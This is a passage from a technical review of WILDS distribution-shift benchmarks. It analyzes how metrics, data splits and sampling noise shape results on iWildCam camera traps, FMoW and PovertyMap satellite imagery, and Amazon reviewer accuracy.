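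The two measures can diverge this far because accuracy weights every picture equally, while macro F1 weights every class equally. A classifier that labeled every picture empty would have 34% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 0.3 out of 100. If a rare species appears in ten of the 42,791 test pictures, those ten account for 0.02 points of accuracy but at least half a point of macro F1. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 as the main score because endangered animals are rare by definition and are often the ones ecologists most need to count. But a model trained with more weight on rare classes had a macro F1 4.8 points below that of ERM.

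Macro F1 also reduces the advantage of having 48 test cameras. If the test cameras are typical of the collection in how many classes each contains, they provide at most about 500 camera-class pairs. The score for a typical species therefore depends on a few cameras, and the score for a rare one may depend on a single camera.

A later method showed a similar split. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, introduced Fish, which favors changes to the network that reduce the loss in several domains at once. For each update, a copy of the network takes one training step on each of several domains in turn, and the original then moves part of the way toward the copy. On iWildCam, Fish started from a network already trained by ERM and visited ten cameras per update. In the first version of the dataset, it scored as follows at the test cameras:

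| Method | Accuracy | F1 weighted by class size | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, trained by Shi and colleagues | 63.0 (0.6) | 62.4 (0.2) | 25.1 (0.2) |
| Fish | 63.2 (0.7) | 64.0 (0.5) | 24.2 (0.9) |

Compared with ERM, Fish raised the F1 score that favors common species but lowered macro F1, which counts all species equally, by 0.9. With three seeds, that drop could be chance. The benchmark's own ERM baseline for that version had a macro F1 of 27.8, so the two laboratories' ERM models differed three times as much as Fish and ERM did.

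Shi and colleagues believe that domain generalization methods fail on iWildCam because it has so many domains, but in one of their own experiments, adding domains helped both Fish and ERM. They made artificial datasets of squares and ovals in which each domain had its own pair of colors, one for each shape, and the test images broke the link between color and shape. Fish classified over 90% of the test images correctly with ten domains and nearly all of them with 20 or more. ERM stayed close to guessing until there were 20 domains and needed 40 to reach 95%. Every domain in that experiment contained both shapes, whereas a wildlife camera photographs only a small fraction of the species, and these missing species may be a greater obstacle than the number of cameras.

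### Choosing a model on 32 cameras

Results on the validation cameras predict large differences between methods on the test cameras better than small ones. The five baseline methods rank almost the same on both sets of cameras by macro F1, with only ERM and CORAL changing places. By accuracy, ERM ranks first on the validation cameras but third on the test cameras. Validation results are still more useful here than in Camelyon17, where results on the validation hospital were no useful guide to test results.

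Irie and colleagues looked at smaller choices, such as when to stop training. They ran ERM with the benchmark's own code and checked the validation score every 1,000 steps instead of after each pass through the data, which takes about 8,000 steps. This alone raised the best validation accuracy from 64.7% to 66.6% and the best validation macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. From each run they kept two versions of the network, one with the best validation accuracy and one with the best validation macro F1. The version with the best validation accuracy was 2.5 points more accurate than the other on the validation cameras (66.6% vs. 64.1%) but 0.4 points less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% vs. 69.0%).

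Irie and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the training, validation and test cameras all differ from one another. But it means that a new method can gain a point or two on the validation cameras without any gain elsewhere, and that two papers can report different results for ERM only because they saved different versions of the network.

### Camera identity and timestamps in newer methods

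Scores have risen a great deal since 2021. Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, reached a macro F1 of 52.9 at the test cameras, higher than the 2021 ERM model's 47.0 at its own training cameras. They started from DINOv3, a large network trained on unlabeled photographs, and continued training it on the iWildCam training pictures without the species labels. An extra loss term makes the network's features more predictive of a metadata field, or less predictive if the term's sign is reversed. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on the labeled pictures. The final model needs no metadata to classify a new picture.

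| Method, all with the same network design | Macro F1 at new cameras |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 10.1 |
| Group DRO | 26.1 |
| CORAL | 38.5 |
| Ordinary training of the whole pretrained network | 43.4 |
| Further training on unlabeled pictures, no metadata | 50.0 |
| Frozen DINOv3 with a small classifier | 51.4 |
| Further training with metadata | 52.9 |

Group DRO and CORAL both did worse than ordinary training in this comparison, even though CORAL could also use unlabeled pictures from the test cameras. Unlike in the 2021 comparison, aligning features lowered the score by about five points. The best earlier system that Gardès and colleagues cite scored 52.0, under a somewhat different procedure.

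The metadata they tried included camera identity and the timestamp. They chose among these fields using the validation cameras, and the final version hides the time of day and does not use camera identity. When they made the features predict every field, including camera identity, macro F1 was 52.7, within 0.2 points of the final version. So a network can do well at new cameras without first learning to ignore which camera took the picture. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that camera identity is only a nuisance, though one dataset and such a small difference cannot settle the question.

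Metadata accounts for a small part of the progress since 2021. It raised the score by 2.9 points when DINOv3 was trained further and by 1.5 points when the network was frozen. Replacing DINOv3 with SigLIP2, a network of similar size trained on pictures with captions, lowered the frozen score from 51.4 to 11.3. Metadata then helped more, raising the score after further training from 16.9 to 21.4, but this was still far below the score of the frozen DINOv3.

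Jiang and colleagues also use camera identity at test time, when it is as easy to obtain as in training. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each training camera on shared features. For a new camera, it measures how closely the style of all the unlabeled pictures resembles that of each training camera, and gives the classifiers of the most similar cameras the most weight. Classifiers for forest cameras therefore have the most influence on how pictures from a new forest camera are labeled. With only 64 training cameras, accuracy rose from 42.3% for ERM to 61.7%, but macro F1 barely changed, from 11.2 to 11.6. ARM-CML, an older method that also adapts to each camera, had lower accuracy (54.1%) but higher macro F1 (14.7).

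The small number of species per camera offers a plausible explanation. A classifier trained at one camera has seen only a few animals, so borrowing from similar cameras helps with the common local species and does little for one that none of them photographed. When Jiang and colleagues gave all the cameras' classifiers equal weight, macro F1 fell to 4.5. (These scores are much lower than those of Gardès and colleagues partly because of the reduced training set, so only comparisons within the experiment are meaningful.)

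Other papers question whether one rule should serve all cameras. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses iWildCam to test the idea that useful features may be shared by some groups of cameras but not by all. *DataS^3* (2025) treats each camera as a separate deployment and selects the training pictures that best suit it. An ecologist who runs a fixed set of cameras for years may find such specialized models more useful than one that works tolerably everywhere.

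Practical systems also remove much of the background before classification, using a detector such as MegaDetector to find the animal and crop the picture around it. Koh and colleagues left this detector out of their baselines, partly because its training data is not public. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a regional model of this kind, DeepFaune-SSA, which had a macro F1 of 0.902 on datasets outside its training distribution. Its accuracy was between 89% and 91% in desert, savanna and woodland. The data and species differ from iWildCam's, so the score is not directly comparable with 52.9. The 95% interval for DeepFaune-SSA's overall accuracy, from 89.4% to 90.8%, comes from resampling whole camera sites, whereas the iWildCam baselines are reported with only the spread over three seeds.

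## Countries and regions as domains: satellite images in FMoW and PovertyMap

FMoW and PovertyMap are WILDS datasets of satellite images whose domains include regions or countries. In FMoW, a network classifies how a building or piece of land is used, and the images come from five world regions. In PovertyMap, a network estimates the wealth of villages in 23 African countries. A region or country is far larger than a hospital or the view of one camera, so much more can vary inside it. In the 2021 baselines, ordinary training had tolerable average scores on both datasets but very low scores on recent images of Africa in FMoW and on rural villages in PovertyMap. The domain labels that the training methods used did not identify either of these groups.

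### Africa before and after 2013

FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, is a collection of over a million satellite images of more than 200 countries from 2002 to 2018. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues kept a subset of the color images, each with one of 62 labels such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". They split this subset by date into a training set of 76,863 images from before 2013, a validation set of 19,915 from 2013 to 2016, and a test set of 22,108 from 2016 onward. Another 11,327 images from before 2013 form the in-distribution (ID) test set. No location is in both training and test, but every set contains images from all five regions.

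The table shows the accuracy of ERM in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Region | Early test images | Late test images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |

The main score for FMoW is accuracy in the worst region, which fell from 58.3% on the early images to 32.3% on the later ones. Accuracy in Africa fell further, by nearly 37 points. The score understates this drop because the worst region on the early images was usually Europe, while Africa was one of the two best. Africa was also generally the worst region for the many models that Miller and colleagues trained, so the result does not depend on one network.

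A gap this large appears only when the effects of time and region combine. The other regions lost much less over the same years, and Africa did better than most on the early images. In a mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training set with images from 2013 to 2018, and worst-region accuracy on the late test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. The shift therefore accounts for about 16 of the 26 points lost. The other ten could come from harder images or from the compromise of fitting one model to both periods.

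### Label shift and other explanations

Label shift may partly explain Africa's low score. Africa's images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single residential units than the other regions' images do. If a network often misclassifies such houses, it will score low in a region with many of them.

But this is a difference between Africa and other places, and it doesn't explain why accuracy in Africa fell over time. Label shift could explain the fall only if the mix of classes among African images changed greatly between the two periods. Suppose that in both periods the network is right on 90% of images in the easy classes and 20% in the hard ones. For accuracy to fall from 69.1% to 32.3%, the hard classes would have to grow from 30% to 82% of the African images. Koh and colleagues found no large change in the class mix between the early and late parts of the whole dataset,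 but Africa contributes so few images that a big change there might not show in the total. A table of African classes by period would show whether the mix changed that much.

Oceania has even fewer training images than Africa, yet its accuracy on late images was the highest of all regions, so a shortage of images does not fully explain Africa's low accuracy either. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinctive and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018. They also considered the effect of a new satellite sensor, WorldView-3, which came into use in 2014. Accuracy declined gradually over the years, with no sharp change in 2014, so they think other factors are responsible.

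### Training on years, scoring on regions

Koh and colleagues used years as the domains for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, although the main score is for the worst region. None of the three methods improved on ERM. Worst-region accuracy was 32.3% for ERM, 31.7% for CORAL, 30.8% for Group DRO and 30.0% for IRM, with standard deviations of about one point over seeds.

This is weak evidence about how useful region labels would be, because the methods were trained without them. Group DRO could give African images more weight only to the extent that they were concentrated in years with a high loss. CORAL matched features across years, so nothing in its objective specifically made the features of African images resemble those of images from other regions.

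Region labels might not have helped Group DRO either. The method gives more weight to groups with higher training loss, and the training data ends before accuracy in Africa falls. If the training losses rank the regions as the early test images do, Group DRO would have moved weight toward Europe and Asia and away from Africa, the region that later did worst.

Validation accuracy also gives little indication of how low worst-region accuracy will be on the test set. ERM's worst-region accuracy was 48.9% on the validation images, which date from 2013 to 2016, more than 16 points above its score on the test years. Irie and colleagues found that small improvements on the validation years need not carry over to the test years. When they selected the saved version of the network by worst-region accuracy, their ERM model beat the official baseline by 1.3 points on validation but scored 0.9 points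 below it on the test.

The baseline also depended on ordinary training settings. Using batches of 20 images instead of 64 raised ERM's worst-region test accuracy from 31.4% to 34.4%. With a learning rate three times as high and more frequent validation checks, ERM reached 34.8%. Fish, which favors updates that help several domains at once, had reached 34.6%. The 0.2-point difference is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.9, so the two are tied on this score. On average accuracy, the retuned ERM was clearly ahead, at 55.6% to 51.8%.

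Fish led the official baseline by only 2.3 points, and retuning alone improved ERM by slightly more. Comparing a new method with an old baseline can therefore make the effect of better settings look like a benefit of domain labels. Fish might also improve with the same settings, so these results do not prove that it is useless.

In more recent work, labels helped more, but the choice of field mattered. Gardès and colleagues compared several methods in 2026 using the same large pretrained network, and report these accuracies for the worst group on FMoW's late images:

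| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the whole network | 40.5 |
| Frozen network with a small classifier | 45.0 |
| CORAL | 45.9 |
| Group DRO | 46.4 |
| Further training on unlabeled images, no metadata | 48.4 |
| The same, with all 13 metadata fields | 48.4 |
| The same, with two selected fields | 53.3 |

CORAL and Group DRO beat ordinary training by more than five points here, although both had lost to it on iWildCam in the same study. Most of that advantage was available without any domain labels, since simply freezing the pretrained network gained 4.5 points. (CORAL also used unlabeled test images.)

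The best version made the features more predictive of the sub-region, a finer division than the five regions, and less predictive of the year. This added 4.9 points, while making the features predict all 13 fields added nothing. Many of those fields describe location in overlapping ways. On iWildCam, though, using every field worked almost as well as using a selection.

Gardès and colleagues compared four kinds of guidance for the further training, some using metadata and some using the land-use labels. Worst-group accuracy ranged only from 72.1% to 72.8% on early images, but from 48.3% to 53.3% on late ones. The version with the lowest score on early images had the highest on late ones, so accuracy on the early, in-distribution images would not have revealed the better choice.

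### One label for a whole continent

A single score for Africa averages over deserts, farmland and large cities in dozens of countries. The network's 32.3% accuracy there could mean that it does about equally badly everywhere, or that half of the images come from countries where it is right 55% of the time, as in Europe, and half from countries where it is right less than 10% of the time. An aid agency that works in one country would need to know which is true.

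Labeling images by region instead of country also changes what kind of shift FMoW appears to contain. All five regions occur in training, so WILDS treats region as a subpopulation shift. But Gardès and colleagues count 146 countries in the training images and 171 in the test images, so at least 25 test countries are new, and part of FMoW is domain generalization at the country level. Some images fall outside the five regions, in a region called "Other". Jiang and colleagues note that the official evaluation leaves this region out of the worst-region score.

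In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) divided FMoW by country instead. They ignored the dates and kept the 25 countries with plenty of data in most categories, which left 152,196 images. For each pair of countries, they trained one network on images from the first and another on images from the second, then tested both on the second. They compared the two test results, so the difficulty of a country's images does not count as a loss in accuracy from transfer.

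They then tested which measures of distance between two countries predict that loss in accuracy. Each measure uses optimal transport, which matches the images of one country with those of the other so that the total distance between matched images is as small as possible. The rank correlation with the loss in accuracy is only 0.24 when that distance is in kilometers, and 0.46 when it is the difference between the images' features from a standard network. The best predictor, at 0.65, used only the images' coordinates, which a model called GeoCLIP had converted into a description of the place. GeoCLIP had learned from photographs on Flickr what different parts of the world look like.

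Distance in kilometers is a poor guide to whether a model will transfer, although grouping countries by continent assumes that nearby places are alike. In a separate experiment on Flickr photographs, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to choose training countries for a model to be used in Brazil. It picked Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal. The FMoW result may differ for countries with little data, which the study had to leave out and which matter most for the score in Africa.

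### Five folds of countries

PovertyMap directly tests transfer across national borders. In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of wealth or spending, so a model that works in countries without a recent survey would be useful. The data comes from *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which combines satellite images of 19,669 villages and urban neighborhoods with the Demographic and Health Surveys, a program of household interviews. Its wealth index is based on possessions such as phones and cars and features of the home such as electricity and floor quality. Each image covers a square 6.72 km wide and includes a channel for lights at night.

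WILDS averages the score over five folds because a single split would leave only four or five countries for testing, and the result would depend heavily on which ones. When Yeh and colleagues tested their own model on countries left out of its training data, it explained just over 50% of the variation in wealth in some and more than 80% in others. In each fold, the model trains on 13 or 14 countries, with four or five others held out for validation and another four or five for testing. Yeh and colleagues had grouped the countries by hand, rather than at random, so that each group had about 3,900 villages. Every country is used for testing in one of the folds.

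Koh and colleagues ran one seed per fold and report the standard deviation across folds. It reflects differences in difficulty between sets of countries as well as random variation between seeds, so it gives some idea of how results vary with the choice of countries. The standard deviation for Camelyon17 reflects only variation between seeds, because every run is tested on the same hospital.

The spread over folds can make two methods look harder to tell apart than they are. On the lower of the urban and rural correlations, ERM scored 0.45 and Group DRO 0.39, each with a standard deviation of 0.06. If their scores were unrelated across folds, the difference would have a standard error of $0.06\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.038$ and could easily be chance. But both methods face the same countries. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9 across folds, the standard error would be

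$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.06^2 \times (1 - 0.9)}{5}} \approx 0.012,$$

and the same difference would be five standard errors. Anyone comparing methods should therefore subtract the scores fold by fold before calculating the spread. Even then the five differences are not fully independent, because the folds share training countries.

Across all villages in the test countries, ERM's and CORAL's predictions both had a correlation of 0.78 with measured wealth, slightly above IRM's (0.77) and Group DRO's (0.75). ERM's correlation was 0.59 among urban villages and 0.46 among rural ones. Its predictions explained 61% of the variance in wealth overall but only 21% in rural areas. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO used countries as their domains, so on PovertyMap too the domain labels used in training differed from the grouping used for the main score, which is urban versus rural.

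Another problem is that group DRO raises the weight of countries with large squared errors, while PovertyMap is scored by correlation, which ignores whether a country's predictions are uniformly too high or too low. A country with noisy survey data could receive a high weight even if the model already ranks its villages as well as possible.

### Why pooling raises a correlation

The overall correlation of 0.78 is higher than the correlations of 0.46 and 0.59 within the two groups that make up the data. This is because African towns are on average much richer than the countryside, and the two are easy to tell apart in a satellite image.

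Suppose half of the places are urban and half rural. Within each group, let true wealth $Y$ and predicted wealth $X$ both have variance 1, with correlation $r$. Let the urban mean be $+\delta$ and the rural mean $-\delta$ for both variables, so the means are $2\delta$ apart. Pooling the groups adds the variation between the means to the variation within the groups:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = r + \delta^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) = 1 + \delta^2.$$

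The pooled correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{r + \delta^2}{1 + \delta^2}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho - r = \frac{(1-r)\,\delta^2}{1+\delta^2},$$

which is positive whenever the means differ and the predictions within groups are imperfect. With $r = 0.5$ and $\delta^2 = 1.27$, $\rho$ is 0.78. This is an illustration and not a fit to PovertyMap, where the groups differ in size and spread. With the same $\delta^2$, a model that could tell town from country but knew nothing else ($r = 0$) would still score 0.56.

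Pooling also makes changes look smaller. A change in $r$ changes $\rho$ by only $1/(1+\delta^2)$ as much, or 44% in the example. In PovertyMap, moving from familiar to new countries lowered the rural correlation from 0.57 to 0.46 and the urban one from 0.66 to 0.59, an average loss of 0.09. The formula predicts an overall loss of about 0.04, and the overall correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.78. The match is partly luck, but these results show that a serious loss within groups can look small in the overall score.

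Pooling countries need not have the same effect, because a model may not know how rich a new country is. If the true means are $\pm\delta$ but the predicted means are $\pm\alpha$, the pooled correlation becomes

$$\rho = \frac{r + \alpha\delta}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2)(1+\delta^2)}}.$$

When the model predicts the same average for both groups ($\alpha = 0$), this is $r/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is less than $r$. Pooling countries did not inflate Yeh and colleagues' results. Their model explained 67% of the variance across all the held-out countries pooled together and 70% on average within each country, so it was doing more than separating rich countries from poor ones. In PovertyMap, pooling urban and rural areas, rather than pooling countries, hides the weak performance.

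In a mixed-to-test comparison, where the training set included villages from every country, the correlation in the test countries was 0.83 overall but only 0.60 in rural areas. The shift between countries therefore explains some of the weakness in rural areas, but much of it remains when the model is trained on villages from the same countries.

Two features of the data could make wealth harder to predict in rural villages. Many villages have faint lights at night or none. Removing the nighttime light channel lowered the correlation in new countries by 0.06 for rural areas and by 0.04 overall. The survey program also shifts the published coordinates to protect privacy, by up to 2 km in urban areas and up to 10 km in rural ones. If the shift exceeds 4.75 km, which is possible only in rural areas, the image misses the village entirely. Yeh and colleagues estimate that this noise reduces by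 0.07 the share of variance explained, so some of the low rural score may come from images of the wrong place.

Whether wealth is harder to predict in rural or urban areas varies by country. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, trained a separate model for each of ten countries. National rank correlations between predicted and measured wealth were between 0.71 and 0.83. In every country, the correlation within urban areas, rural areas or both was at least 0.09 lower than the national one. Rural areas were harder in Colombia, Peru and the United States, but urban areas were harder in the other seven, including Kenya and Nigeria. An aid program that used these predictions to find the poorest fifth of rural areas, or of urban areas, would therefore be less accurate than the national correlation suggests.

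### Neighboring villages on both sides of a split

To measure ID performance on PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues randomly split the villages in the training countries into training, validation and test sets. Two villages a few kilometers apart can end up in different sets, with images that show some of the same ground. Nearby villages also tend to be about equally wealthy. A network can therefore do well on an ID test village by recognizing its surroundings from a training image, which is impossible in a new country.

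Yeh and colleagues had prevented this in their own tests within countries. They used a clustering algorithm to find villages with overlapping images, however small the overlap, and always kept such villages in the same fold. They found a much smaller loss at national borders than Koh and colleagues did. The gap in WILDS can be written as

$$A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{new}} = \left(A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{separate}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{separate}} - A_{\text{new}}\right),$$

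where $A_{\text{separate}}$ is the score on villages in familiar countries whose images do not overlap with any training image. The first part is the advantage of having neighbors in the training set, and only the second is the cost of crossing a border. Koh and colleagues offer the different splits as the explanation for their larger loss. (Yeh and colleagues also trained separate models for the two tests, while WILDS uses one model for both.) The mixed-to-test comparison has the same weakness, because its extra training villages are a random sample from the test countries and may be neighbors of the test villages.

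Koh and colleagues defend the random split by arguing that memorizing places becomes reasonable as surveys cover more of a country. Aiken and colleagues also chose random splits, because governments often use such maps to fill gaps between surveyed places. $A_{\text{random}}$ is the relevant score for that purpose. It is misleading only as a baseline for measuring how much performance drops across a national border.

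A study of Sri Lanka suggests how large the neighbor effect can be. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) used phone records and satellite data to rank the country's 13,985 smallest administrative units by poverty. They took the poorest quarter of units according to a census index of household assets, and measured what share of them the model also placed in its poorest quarter. This score was 87.0% with a random split and 82.9% when they kept all the units of a larger district on the same side of the split. The true effect may exceed this 4.1-point difference, because neighboring districts can still be alike, and Algama and colleagues could not establish whether the network that produced their image features had already learned from the held-out districts.

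Grouping the data by something other than country can put the same country in both the training and test sets. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) forms its five folds from whole surveys, and Senegal's four surveys are spread over three folds. When the 2018 survey is in the test set, the other three are in training or validation, so the fold does not test a new country.

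In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) split data from about 70,000 neighborhoods in 38 African countries differently depending on the question. To measure general accuracy, they kept overlapping images in the same set but allowed a country to appear in both training and test. Their model explained 75% of the variance in wealth under this split. To simulate aid in countries without training data, they held out whole countries.

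Even at 75%, there is a lot of uncertainty about any one neighborhood. Pettersson and colleagues calculated ranges that should contain a neighborhood's true wealth 90% of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100. Centered on the average, a range that wide would extend from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator. When they used the model's best guesses to classify neighborhoods as above or below a poverty line of 20 points, they misclassified 20% of those below the line and 13% of those above it.

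Holding out whole countries treats each country as one domain, but differences within a country can be large. Algama and colleagues also trained on eight of Sri Lanka's nine provinces and tested on the ninth. The model found 94.4% of the poorest quarter in Western Province but only 46.1% in Northern Province. Choosing at random would find 25%. Differences in phone coverage, livelihoods or the history of conflict might explain the gap, but Algama and colleagues did not test these explanations. Their model also ranked rural areas more accurately than urban ones, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.52, the reverse of the pattern in PovertyMap.

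## Users as domains: Amazon reviews and online comments

In Amazon-WILDS, a set of 539,502 product reviews, each domain is one reviewer. A classifier reads a review and predicts its star rating, from one to five. CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, groups online comments by the demographic identities they mention, regardless of who wrote them. In the 2021 baselines, models trained in the ordinary way had good average accuracy on both datasets but did badly on some reviewers and on comments mentioning some identities. The differences between reviewers are too large to be due to chance, yet using the reviewer labels in training did not improve results. On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points, but nearly all of that gain is possible without demographic labels.

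### Seventy-five reviews per reviewer

Koh and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to the training, validation and test sets. They also held out some of the training reviewers' reviews to measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

| Part of the split | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| ID test | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
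| OOD validation | 1,334 | 100,050 |
| OOD test | 1,334 | 100,050 |

The total is 3,920 reviewers, as reported in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. The original overview's count of 2,586 omits one of the two held-out sets, and the figure of 5,008 training reviewers does not match this split.

Each reviewer in the evaluation sets contributes exactly 75 reviews. The main score is the model's accuracy on reviews by the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does worse for a tenth of the reviewers. Koh and colleagues took this measure from research on training models across many people's devices, where an average can hide users for whom the system works badly.

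The table gives the 2021 results in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds in parentheses. "Reweighted" is ordinary training with equal weight on each star rating.

| Method | New reviewers, average | New reviewers, 10th percentile | Familiar reviewers, average | Familiar reviewers, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) | 74.7 (0.1) | 57.3 (0.0) |
| CORAL | 71.1 (0.3) | 52.9 (0.8) | 73.4 (0.2) | 55.1 (0.4) |
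| IRM | 70.5 (0.3) | 52.4 (0.8) | 72.9 (0.2) | 54.7 (0.0) |
| Group DRO | 70.0 (0.5) | 53.3 (0.0) | 72.5 (0.3) | 55.8 (1.0) |
| Reweighted | 68.6 (0.6) | 52.0 (0.0) | 70.7 (0.4) | 54.4 (0.4) |

The 10th-percentile score is too coarse to rank these methods. Each reviewer's accuracy is measured on 75 reviews, so it moves in steps of 1.33 points. Group DRO scored 53.3% with no spread, which means the 10th-percentile reviewer had 40 of 75 reviews classified correctly in all three runs. ERM's 53.8% would result from two runs with 40 correct and one with 41. Average accuracy separates the methods better, and Group DRO's is 1.9 points lower than ERM's.

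### How much of the spread is chance

Accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. Some of this spread would appear even if the model were equally good for everyone, because 75 reviews are a small sample. If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 71.9%, the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.719 \times 0.281}{75}} \approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 points. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which here is $71.9 - 1.28 \times 5.2 \approx 65.2\%$. Koh and colleagues calculated 65.4% from the binomial distribution. The actual score is nearly 12 points lower, so reviewers really do differ.

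To estimate how much they differ, let $p_u$ be the true accuracy on reviewer $u$, with mean $\bar p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ across reviewers. The accuracy $\hat p_u$ measured on $n$ reviews then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_u) = \sigma_B^2 + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sigma_B^2}{n}.$$

The second term is sampling noise. If the measured accuracies are roughly normal, their standard deviation is $(71.9 - 53.8)/1.28 \approx 14.1$ points. Solving for $\sigma_B$ with $n = 75$ gives about 13 points. This figure is rough because the real distribution has a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, in which an accuracy of 12% would be more than four standard deviations below the mean and should almost never occur among 1,334 people.

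Noise matters less here than one might infer from the 65.4%, because variances add and standard deviations do not. With a true standard deviation of 13 points, the 10th percentile of the true accuracies would be about 55%, so noise accounts for only about one point of the 18-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile.

Noise matters much more in a similar experiment on Yelp reviews, which Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS. Average accuracy was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%, close to the Amazon results. But each Yelp reviewer had only 25 test reviews, so chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. The same calculation gives a true standard deviation of about 8 points and a true 10th percentile of about 61%. So although the raw scores are nearly the same, the model's true accuracy varies considerably less between users on Yelp than on Amazon.

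Comparing a spread with the wrong amount of noise can also create the appearance of differences that do not exist. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate between demographic groups, found that 32 of 40 results appeared to exceed the noise when a naive comparison measured the spread of six group scores against the difference between two repeated runs. Six random scores tend to spread further than two, and after correcting for this, 22 of those results no longer stood out.

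### Reviewers whose stars are hard to predict

Most of the gap between ERM's average and 10th-percentile accuracy already exists among familiar reviewers, where it is 17.4 points. Moving from familiar to new reviewers lowers the average by 2.8 points and the 10th percentile by 3.5. In WILDS terms, nearly all of the loss is subpopulation shift rather than domain generalization.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* includes a stronger test, in which the model also trained on about 200 other reviews by each test reviewer, with their star ratings. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose only from 54.2% to 56.4%. Labeled reviews from the test reviewers were therefore not enough to raise it much, at least for a model that sees only the text and not the writer's name.

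Koh and colleagues suggest that some people write reviews that give little indication of their ratings. Someone may describe a product's size and color in the same flat tone whether it earns three stars or five. No model could reliably predict these ratings from the text, so low accuracy would reflect a hard task rather than a distribution shift. A test-to-test comparison could check this by training a model only on such reviewers, but each of them has too few reviews.

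This would also explain why Group DRO failed. If the reviewers with the highest loss have unpredictable ratings, giving them extra weight does not improve the model and leaves less weight for the other reviewers. Weighting each star rating equally did not help either, so the problem is not simply that some ratings are rare.

People may also use the scale differently, so that the same praise means five stars from one reviewer and four from another. If so, a model could do better with information about the reviewer. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding 20 other reviews by the same person to the input, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%, or one more correct prediction per 75 reviews. In their experiment on disputed sentences, adding an annotator's demographic profile had produced a much larger gain of 41 points.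 Writing style may reveal little about how someone uses the stars, in which case a few of the person's past ratings would help more. Zhu and colleagues quote a best score of 54.7% from the official leaderboard, so progress since 2021 has been slight.

Each Amazon review has only one rating, by its own author, so the data cannot be used to separate personal scales from uninformative text. Separating them requires many people to rate the same thing. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analyzes 11,723 artworks, each rated by 24 people. After subtracting each artwork's average, 62% of the variance in ratings remained. At least part of this was lasting taste, since people's preferences for abstract over figurative art had a correlation of 0.96 between two halves of the data.

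Such differences can be real across a population but hard to measure for one person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines which features people reward in AI responses. People differed reliably in how much they rewarded length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average weight of 0.23. But estimates for the same person agreed poorly between different sets of their conversations, so a system that adapts to each user might adapt mostly to noise.

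Individuals are also inconsistent in their own ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a study of the human ratings used to train language models, reports 44 cases in which one annotator gave the same prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. The study selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they do not show how common it is. They do show that a person does not always apply one fixed rule, so even a model fitted closely to one reviewer may fail to predict some of that reviewer's ratings.

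### The 150-review minimum

Koh and colleagues first kept only reviewers and products with at least 30 reviews each, then only reviewers with at least 150 suitable reviews, which leaves 75 per reviewer for evaluation and at least 75 for training. They also removed very long reviews and any text that appeared more than once, partly to eliminate generic reviews.

The dataset therefore represents prolific reviewers of much-reviewed products. It leaves out ordinary customers who write two reviews a year, along with the stock phrases they might use. A system deployed on all of Amazon would process many of their reviews, and its accuracy on them could be higher or lower.

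The minimum is necessary for scoring individuals. With ten reviews each, the noise in a reviewer's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 14 points, more than the real differences between reviewers. (iWildCam, which includes cameras with a single picture, avoids this problem by not scoring cameras individually.)

But measuring how much reviewers differ as a group does not require so many reviews from each. Take two random reviews by the same person, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the two results are independent given the person's true accuracy, then across reviewers

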